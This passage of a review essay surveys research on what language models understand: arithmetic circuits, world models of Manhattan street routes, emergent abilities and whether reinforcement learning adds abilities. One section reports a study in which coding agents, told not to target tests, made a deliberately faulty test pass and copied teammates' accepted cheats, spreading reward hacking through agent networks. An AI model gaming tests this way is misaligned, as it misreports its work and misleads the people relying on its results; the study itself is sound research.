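The model therefore used the diagnosis as a step in reaching its answer, at least in this case. This is more than matching words but less than a doctor's understanding, because a model could get from symptoms to a disease and then to further symptoms using only two lists of associations, without representing how preeclampsia harms the eyes or the liver.

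### Two ways of adding

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths through the network. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. The last digit is enough to correct any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the one. The tracing showed no sign that it had used this method. This fits Zhang's claim that explaining and doing rely on separate parts of the network, although here Claude both described a correct method and added correctly.

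Queloz and Beckmann warn that finding only the rough estimate would not show that the model can't add, because a crude method can be one part of an accurate one. It is less clear whether the combined method amounts to understanding addition. The model represents the size of a sum and the pattern of its last digits, but apparently not the reason that carrying works.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has something closer to a general method for addition. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues asked it questions such as "What month is eight months after June?" Queloz and Beckmann report that the model turns June into 6 and adds 8 to get 14. Later layers subtract 12 to get 2, which is February. The model uses the same 28 neurons to add ordinary numbers, days of the week and hours. Feucht and colleagues had expected it to count around a circle of 12 months, since models are known to represent months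 that way.

Those neurons represent numbers as positions on several circles, with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 places. On the circle with 5 places, 14 is in the same position as 4, 9 and 19, but all four are in different positions on the circle with 20 places, so the two circles together distinguish 14 from the other three.

A stored list of facts about months would not explain why the model uses the same neurons for both months and hours. The finding also counts against Zhang's claim that a network's weights can't carry out exact symbolic calculation, at least for sums of this size. But a model with a general method in one part may not always use that method. Other researchers found that Llama 3 does much of its arithmetic with rules of thumb that each work only for certain ranges of numbers.

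A model's internal categories may also differ from ours. Mondorf and colleagues found that their models' representations of the grid puzzles fell into groups according to what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them. Human categories, such as "inside and outside", had much less influence on the grouping. Grouping alone is weaker evidence than a suppression test, but it suggests that a model can lack the concept a puzzle's designer intended and still represent a different general concept.

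### The map of Manhattan

The model that learned street directions in Manhattan is the best-studied case of a mismatch between behaviour and internals. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned routes between points in the city into lines of text, each with a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "N NW NE E". They then trained transformers from scratch, without a map, to predict the next direction. One learned from the shortest routes, one from routes close to the shortest, and one from 91 million random walks.

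All three almost always chose a turn that was possible at the taxi's location. Vafa and colleagues argue that this is a weak test. They give the example of a game like Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. They used real streets wherever they could and added a false one only when a route required it. The map from the random-walk model still had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross other streets. Random errors couldn't account for this, because putting them into correct routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

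Detours also made the models produce fewer valid routes. In one test, the researchers replaced some of a model's turns with the legal turn it had given the lowest probability. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. The random-walk model was much more robust, but only about half of its routes were valid when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

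Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for a map inside the random-walk model. They computed a feature for each intersection by taking the model's average internal activity when the taxi was there and subtracting its average over all intersections. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use these features to recognize the taxi's position on new rides with at least 90% accuracy.

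To test whether the model used the features, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one turn away from the destination but required turns in different directions. While the taxi was at one intersection, they replaced its feature in the model's activity with the feature for the other. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that would have been right at the other intersection, which it never did without the change.

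The model had also learned the streets. From its internal activity and a direction of travel, the researchers could identify the next intersection 89% of the time, even for intersections they hadn't used to develop the method. They also found an internal representation of the direction of the destination. When they removed this representation, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

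According to Beckmann and colleagues, the impossible streets appeared because the model sometimes misidentified the taxi's position on this map. It has to represent more than 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers, so the intersections' features overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position becomes too weak, the feature for another intersection can become stronger, and the model can then choose a turn that is possible there but not where the taxi is. This confusion often causes no error, because intersections with similar features usually allow the same turns.

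The signal was weakest when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up only 0.1% of those in the model's training, compared with 5.4% of those in the test that produced the strange map. Forced detours create the same situation because they keep pushing the taxi away from its destination.

When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides with an impossible turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. On the detour test, the success rate rose only from 63% to 72%. Losing track of its position therefore seems to explain most of the model's impossible turns on ordinary long rides, but a smaller part of its failures on the detour test. Some of the remaining failures may occur because a model trained on random walks tends to wander and can run out of moves.

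The two groups also define recovering a map differently. Vafa and colleagues require a model to accept exactly the routes that are possible in the real city, so the random-walk model fails whatever the cause of its errors. Beckmann and colleagues ask whether the model contains an accurate map and uses it to choose turns. The random-walk model therefore does much better on a model-based account of understanding than its routes suggested.

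The other two models do not. The first column of figures below comes from Vafa and colleagues, and the rest come from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Model trained on | Valid routes without detours | Intersections the researchers could reliably recognize | Next intersection correctly worked out | Successful rides with forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 13% | 24% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest routes | 96% | 17% | 12% | 0.2% |
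| Random walks | 99% | 99.6% | 89% | 63% |

Without detours, the shortest-route model found the shortest possible route 97% of the time. Using a different method, Vafa and colleagues could also read the taxi's position from the model's activity 91% of the time. But they found little sign that the model had learned how the streets connect, and it failed as soon as the taxi left its usual routes, so the original conclusion still looks right for this model.

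### How much one answer proves

Nobody could have picked out the model with the accurate map from its ordinary routes, because all three models did almost equally well. Detours do separate them, but a success tells us much more than a failure. Suppose a new model is as likely to have an accurate map as not. If it has one, it completes 63% of detour rides, like the random-walk model. If it doesn't, it completes 0.2%, like the model trained on nearly shortest routes. After it fails one ride, the probability that it has a map is

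0.37 / (0.37 + 0.998) ≈ 27%

After a single failure, there is therefore still a fair chance that the model has a map. A single success raises that probability to 99.7%, because a model without a map would almost never succeed. Three failures in a row would lower it to about 5%, if the rides were independent.

The calculation is possible only because Beckmann and colleagues looked inside models with and without an accurate map and could compare their scores. When a leading model passes a medical exam, nobody knows how well it would have done without an accurate grasp of how diseases work.

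## Whether abilities emerge suddenly, and how far emergence extends

The three Manhattan models ended up with different abilities because they trained on different routes. A model's size also affects what it can do. Developers have often found that a large model can do something that smaller models of the same family can't do at all, and researchers call such abilities emergent. They disagree about whether these abilities appear suddenly, partly because they use "emergent" in three different ways.

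### Three meanings of "emergent"

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%.

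Wei and colleagues also considered such abilities unpredictable, because extending the trend from smaller models would not have revealed them. This is a separate claim, since a change that comes with size can still be predictable. A growth chart, for example, shows roughly when a six-year-old will be tall enough to reach the top shelf. Their best example of a surprise is a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

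The third meaning comes from the study of complex systems. For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence requires that a simpler description of a system becomes possible and still predicts what the system will do. For example, an engineer can calculate how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density, without tracking individual molecules. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) conclude that a sudden rise in test scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense.

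### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the reported jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is 10 tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, then

accuracy = p^10

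| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as p rises, but the share of perfect answers stays close to zero until p reaches about 0.8, then jumps from 11% to 90%. The weakest model in the table gets about one answer in a thousand right, so on a test of 200 questions it would score exactly zero about four times in five and seem to have no ability. The same arithmetic can make accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fall sharply as the number of disks grows.

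Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in scores even though the answer is a single letter. A model choosing between two options gets no marks if it gives the right one a probability of 49%, but full marks at 51%. The Brier score, here the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, but the number of tokens that needed correcting fell smoothly. When the researchers added more test questions, even the smallest model scored better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities previously identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two measures, exact match or multiple choice.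 The researchers also made steady improvement look sudden in networks that recognize handwritten digits, by giving them credit only for getting a whole set of images right.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this objection. They found that small models were getting better at predicting the right answers on six of their tasks while the usual scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because it didn't account for why a model's intermediate steps suddenly became better than chance.

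For many purposes the all-or-nothing score is also the one that matters. A phone number with one wrong digit is as useless as one with five. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point in its guide to the dispute, and adds that researchers devised the smooth measures only after they had seen the jumps. Devising such measures in advance is harder. Partial credit is easy to give for a sum, but there is no obvious way to give it for a task such as helping to plan a biological attack. Forecasters who tried to predict test scores in 2021 badly underestimated how well models would do a year later, though their next set of forecasts was much better.

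Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a score need not come from an abrupt change in the model. They said explicitly that models might still have emergent abilities, but some readers thought they had claimed more. The science committee of the US House of Representatives, for example, wrote that their statistics had "debunked" emergent abilities. To find out whether models themselves ever change abruptly, researchers needed measures that can't create a jump, and many more models.

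### Two hundred models of the same size

Most charts of emergence show one model at each size, because training is expensive. But a model's parameters start as random numbers, so a second model with the same design and data may turn out differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers. The models trained on sums with up to 35 digits and were tested on sums with 40.

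At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. Models with a single layer never handled the longer sums, however wide the layer, although they did perfectly on sums of familiar length. A successful group suddenly appeared at three layers, and its share of the 200 models then grew gradually with size.

A gradual change like this can look sudden to a researcher who trains only one model at each size. Suppose the chance of success is 10% at the smallest of four sizes, then 30%, 60% and 95%. About three times in four, the researcher will see failure up to some size and success from there on. The jump will come at the second size 15% of the time, at the third 36% and at the fourth 24%, so researchers who run the same experiment could report different thresholds.

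Zhao and colleagues rescored the models by how badly each one did on its worst token, a measure that changes smoothly, and still found the two groups. The groups therefore didn't result from all-or-nothing scoring. This is evidence against the strongest form of the measurement objection, that smooth measures always reveal smooth progress.

They found the same split in real language models, though for a modest ability. They reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, in 80 different random ways. They then trained the 80 versions on news text, with multiple-choice questions making up 10% of the mixture. Some versions scored close to zero, and the rest scored at least 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options. The successful versions had mainly learned to give their answer in the required form. All 80 versions of a model three times as large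 learned to do this.

A third experiment tested which rule models learn for turning statements into questions. They could learn to move either the main auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?", and the training examples never showed which was right. On test sentences where the rules give different answers, three-layer models typically scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were more systematic, and most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule, moving the first auxiliary.

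### The moment an ability appears

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in training when a model gains an ability. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They studied models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten random starts at each size.

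In one task, the model is given a list of numbers and then the same list without its last number, which it has to supply. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Even models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, though larger models usually learned it earlier. The probability of the right number stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, at most 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000. Since a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, the scoring didn't create this jump.

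The model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens each position draws on, changed at the same time. Two heads can work together to repeat a list, much like the circuit that completes "Michael Jordan". The two heads the researchers picked out spread their attention fairly evenly before the ability appeared and attended to the right tokens afterwards.

To test whether these attention patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues copied them from the first saved version of the model that could do the task into the version saved just before it, which couldn't. They ran the same text through both versions and made one attention head in the earlier version attend to whatever the same head in the later version attended to. After trying this with each head separately, they transplanted the patterns of the 16 heads that helped most, all at once.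 The earlier version then gave the right answer a probability close to the later version's.

The earlier copy could therefore already do most of the rest of the task once something directed its attention heads to the right places. But the transplanted patterns came from the text the model had to complete, so they partly pointed it towards the answer. This makes the experiment better evidence of what the earlier copy lacked than of how close it was to learning the task on its own.

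A puzzle helps explain why such patterns can appear suddenly. The model sees 16 digits, each 0 or 1, and for each digit of the answer it must say whether the sum of three particular input digits is odd or even. Knowing two of the three doesn't help, because the third still determines whether the sum is odd or even. The models made no visible progress for long stretches, then suddenly got one digit of the answer right. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the correct digits from the start, the models learned the puzzle smoothly and almost immediately. Models with more heads learned it faster, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right digits. That could be one reason larger language models gain abilities sooner.

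Even on the repetition task, a model learned different examples at different times, so an average over many examples would rise more gradually than the result for any one of them. Baherwani and colleagues favour the explanation that a model's smooth overall improvement is the sum of many small, sudden gains. If so, Schaeffer and colleagues' curves could be correct even though individual abilities appear abruptly.

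All the Pythia models had fewer than half a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary. It is still unknown whether a leading model's skill at proving theorems arises in this way. We can't find out by comparing commercial models. GPT-5 solved 205 planning tasks where GPT-4.1 had solved 20, but the two differ in much more than size, including the later training that turns a language model into a reasoning model.

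### More with less

These experiments are also relevant to emergence as complex-systems researchers understand it. Berti and colleagues suggest asking whether a simple mechanism inside the network accompanies the ability, whether changing that mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether researchers can predict the behaviour from it without referring to the individual weights. The attention heads in the repetition task do well on the first two questions. Researchers have not yet checked most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue this way.

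Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence for emergence has to be stronger for language models than for physical systems. A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing full of facts and methods, so training may in effect have programmed its abilities into it. A sudden improvement doesn't rule this out, because software that nobody would call emergent can also go from useless to working when a programmer adds the last missing part.

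In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues distinguished emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A capability is skill at some kind of task. Intelligence, as they use the word, means doing "more with less" by solving many problems with a few compact ideas that are easy to adapt. Their example is the inverse square law, which says that gravity weakens with the square of the distance and, slightly modified, also describes electric forces and sound. A calculator contains many efficient methods but can't turn one into another, so it has capability without intelligence. They concluded that language models had at best shown emergent capability.

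Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to be an example of doing more with more, since it would fill 60,000 pages. But a proof that long could still rest on a few compact ideas. Experts haven't yet been able to follow the argument, so they can't say whether this one does.

Daniel Kilov, a philosopher at the Australian National University, replies that most human thinking would fail the same test. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) cites an experiment from 1980 in which people read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small groups, because a large force would set off mines on the roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without damaging the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version of the experiment, only 3 of 15 people found this solution when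 nobody told them that the story was relevant.

Human experts are often no more flexible. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a picture book. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the strongest players had the most trouble adapting. Kilov argues that experts seem flexible mainly because they have seen so many cases and have a routine for each. If we call this intelligence in people, he says, we should also accept that a machine with millions of separate skills, which he calls an "archipelago of experts", could be generally intelligent.

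The tumour experiment supports Kilov's argument less than it first seems to. With a hint that the story might help, everyone in one version solved the problem, and 76% of people in another found at least part of the solution. They could apply an idea from warfare to medicine once they knew to try, so before the hint they had lacked the ability to notice the connection. Kilov also accepts that the inverse square law is a real case of emergent intelligence. His evidence is therefore a good reason not to require emergent intelligence of every system we call intelligent, but it doesn't remove the difference between having one idea that covers many cases and having many separate routines.

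It also complicates the argument about jagged abilities from Melanie Mitchell, whom Kilov criticizes. Her argument relies on the observation that people who are good at one skill are usually good at related ones, and Kilov gives many examples of experts who aren't. But the radiologists were as good as anyone else at finding Waldo. Experts working outside their field usually still have ordinary competence, whereas a model may fail at something nearly everyone can do.

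### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Emergence can also extend beyond a single model, when agents in a group do things they would rarely do alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems that each had one faulty test. That test required a wrong answer, as if a test of addition required 2 + 2 to equal 5, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

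Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked. Most of the agents were copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. The figures below are all for gpt-5.6-luna but come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

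| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with an empty record | 33% |
| Record contained only honest work | 4% |
| Record contained a cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| Record contained an accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Record contained a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

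Vaid traced the rise (from 7% to 33%) to one sentence in the team's instructions rather than to teamwork itself. The sentence said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 when Vaid removed it for agents in teams.

Part of the gap between 4% and 94% may also be due to differences between problems. Teammates worked on the same problem, and one that was easier to cheat on would make both the first cheat and later ones more likely. Another experiment avoids this difficulty because Vaid chose how many accepted cheats each agent saw. After seeing one, 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 44% of those that saw none. The share also rose for two other OpenAI models, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the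 faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The models' parameters were fixed during these experiments, so the agents were reacting to text in their context. Vaid presented an accepted cheat to agents as either a teammate's work or their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied it when it seemed to be a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when it seemed to be their own. The tendency to copy is therefore largely a property of the individual agent, while a group supplies cheats to copy and a way for them to spread.

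To see how far cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. Rates like these could support a simpler description in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, as when epidemiologists forecast an outbreak from contacts and infection rates without modelling anyone's cells. But the rates would have to hold for more than one problem, and on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

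Cheating once can also affect an agent's later work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect did not carry over to the new conversation.

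Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting a message that named the faulty test and the rule. In teams with one cheater and no accepted label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted a label for it.

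## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

A model can also get much better without getting larger, as R1-Zero did on the AIME during reinforcement learning. The training may have taught it to solve problems that the base model couldn't. Or it may mostly have raised the success rate on problems that the base model could already solve occasionally.

The second explanation is plausible because the model has to produce a correct attempt before the training program can make such attempts more likely. If nothing else happens, reinforcement learning only selects among the base model's solutions, and the first round of training limits what the finished model can do. Developers would then do better to spend their effort on the base model and its data, as Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*

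### What many attempts can show

Researchers investigate this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance p of being correct, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right once in 100 attempts scores 1% at k = 1, about 47% at k = 64 and about 92% at k = 256.

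Training can raise a model's score with one attempt per problem (k = 1) but lower it with 256 attempts (k = 256). Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. The average score rises from 16% to 45% at k = 1 but falls from nearly 100% to 61% at k = 256, because the trained model rarely solves the second problem.

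Pass@k can count a lucky guess as an ability. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random would score about 23% at k = 256. A language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually answer any question correctly, and the measure would be meaningless. Any claim about what a base model "can" solve therefore depends on how many attempts it gets. Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability either, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time.

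### Evidence that the abilities were already there

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, makes the best-known case that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities. It compared base and trained models from several families on mathematics and programming. The base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. The paper also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, can add new ways of reasoning.

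Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, chose 29 school-mathematics problems that a base model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong when it always picked the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they let the base model try each problem 64 times with some randomness, it solved all 29. It succeeded on 23.5% of attempts on average, which is too high for most of these successes to have been luck.

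Some of the improvement in such experiments comes from learning to format answers rather than from better mathematics. Du and colleagues trained another small model with a reward that required the right answer in a particular format. After a short period of training, the share of answers that met both conditions rose from 5% to 17.5%, while the share that were right in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. On one problem, the untrained model correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but left out the required markers. Longer training did improve the mathematics modestly, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30% to about 41%.

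Another test put a few worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model. On school problems, the examples raised accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the 76.0% the trained model reached without examples. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the model must already have had most of the ability. On harder competition problems, the examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%.

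### Knowing how and knowing when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce a trained model's results by steering its base model. They sorted the sentences in the trained model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds of move, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each kind, they found a direction in which to steer the base model's internal activity to make that move more likely.

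The base model then wrote solutions while the trained model ran alongside it. Wherever the two would have chosen different tokens, the researchers used the trained model's internal activity to identify the kind of move it was about to make, and pushed the base model in the matching direction. They measured how much of the improvement this recovered:

share recovered = (steered base − base) / (trained − base)

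The answer depended heavily on how the trained model had learned to reason. These are the results for five of the nine pairs of models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| How the trained model learned | Parameters | Base | Steered base | Trained | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 billion | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
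| Another model's outputs | 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| Another model's outputs | 32 billion | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Both | 32 billion | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three sets of problems, steering recovered about 76% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, but in its detailed results the four distilled models average 8.5%, and the average reaches 11% only if the model trained in both ways is included. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use moves it already has, whereas distillation changes the moves themselves. They acknowledge that a weakness in their steering method could also explain the low figures for distilled models.

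The 76% average overstates the case for selection in the larger models. On both sets of competition problems, steering recovered only 49 to 60% of the improvement in the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Knowing when to use a move can also be a large part of an ability. A beginner who has learned the rules of chess can make any move a grandmaster makes, but the grandmaster's training has added knowledge of when to make it. In the steering experiment, this knowledge of timing came from the trained model, not the base model.

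### The choices that make the difference

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that most of the improvement from reinforcement learning can come from a small share of a model's word choices. They tested Qwen3-4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters, on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%.

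They first tested whether the training had only made the base model's most probable solutions more probable. They used the base model without further training and aimed to sample each response in proportion to the fourth power of its probability, so that a response twice as likely as another would become 16 times as likely. This helped a little on easier problems, but on the AIME it was no better overall than always picking the most probable token. The result counts against the simplest version of selection but doesn't rule out selection altogether, because reinforcement learning favours correct solutions, which may not be the base model's most probable ones.

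Next, they let the base model write but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%, a gain 90.5% as large as the one from training. A single replacement can change everything the base model writes after it, and these responses were almost twice as long as its usual ones.

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". Making the base model start with that word, with no other help, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, more than a third of the improvement. This is a simple case of the helpful prompt additions that Kambhampati describes. The later replacements contributed more, and simple rules couldn't reproduce their effect. The trained model wrote "Wait" much more often than the base model, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed kinds of places lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Like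 Venhoff and colleagues' results, this suggests that timing is important. But about three-quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful responses were ordinary changes of wording, so a short list of reasoning moves probably leaves out much of what the model learned.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
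| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

These figures come from a separate, larger run. By 256 attempts, the base model had caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But the base model with borrowed tokens did better than the trained model, which suggests that the trained model had learned more than its own score shows. A lack of variety may have lowered that score. In 16 attempts at a problem, the trained model typically began in about three different ways, compared with nearly 16 for the base model, so it may have kept repeating the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the training created solutions the base model could never reach, and the borrowed-token version's lead over the base model could be due to chance.

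### Evidence that training adds abilities

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can gain an ability by becoming more reliable at the individual steps the ability requires. They trained models on four invented systems of algebra that were unlikely to appear in the models' training text. In one, based on the Enigma cipher machine, a setting is three letters. To combine two settings, the model adds the alphabet positions of their first letters, then their second and third, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. For instance, BCZ and CAB make DCA. The training problems had only one such step, while the test problems had two to five.

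Before training, the models failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these problems, with an average success rate of about 60% on the ones they solved. To exclude lucky guesses, Wang and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt in eight was correct.

They attribute the change to the way success rates multiply across the steps of a long task. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If training raises the success rate per step to 70%, the model completes all five 16.8% of the time.

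The same numbers are also consistent with the view that reinforcement learning selects abilities the model already has. Even with a 0.24% success rate per attempt, the untrained model would have about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Wang and colleagues say that the training may not have added any new knowledge. Whether the result counts as a new ability therefore depends partly on how the term is defined, but the practical difference between the trained and untrained models grows quickly with task length. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps they had previously done well.

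Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to help models with problems they never solve. Models can't learn from these problems through ordinary reinforcement learning, because every advantage is zero. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find out which were hard or out of reach. They then trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of those problems, and afterward used reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

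Averaged over five models, this training raised pass@256 on competition problems by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Before the new training, the five models had failed to solve a combined 538 test problems in 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. Afterward, they solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before. This is good evidence that training can extend what a model solves, but not that reinforcement learning alone can, because the models also learned from a teacher.

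The test conditions may also have made the starting models look weaker than they were. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 23% of the 2024 AIME problems and 12% of the 2025 ones in 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues' base model of the same size, which had received less training, solved 68% of the problems from 2022 to 2025. A gap this large probably comes partly from settings such as maximum answer length, so the starting models may already have been able to solve some of the 226 problems.

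### Agents and the number of steps

An agent is limited by how many times it can use a tool in each attempt, as well as by the number of attempts. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent usually has to search for the director's name and then for that person. If each attempt allows only one search, the agent can't do the second, however many attempts it makes. Zhai and colleagues therefore measure pass@(k, T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows up to T rounds of interaction with a tool.

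A model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 200 search questions and compared with the original model on 100 new questions that required two searches in sequence. With 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds per attempt, the original model solved 77 questions and the trained one solved 81. The trained model was slightly worse on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but moved ahead as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics.

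The difference is small, however. The trained model solved five questions that the original didn't and failed one that the original solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems unrelated to the training, the trained model solved three that the original didn't and failed three that the original solved. Zhai and colleagues also conclude that the training shifted the model towards the more successful of the strategies it already had. Such training selects among existing strategies, even if the agent ends up solving new questions.

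### Which results conflict

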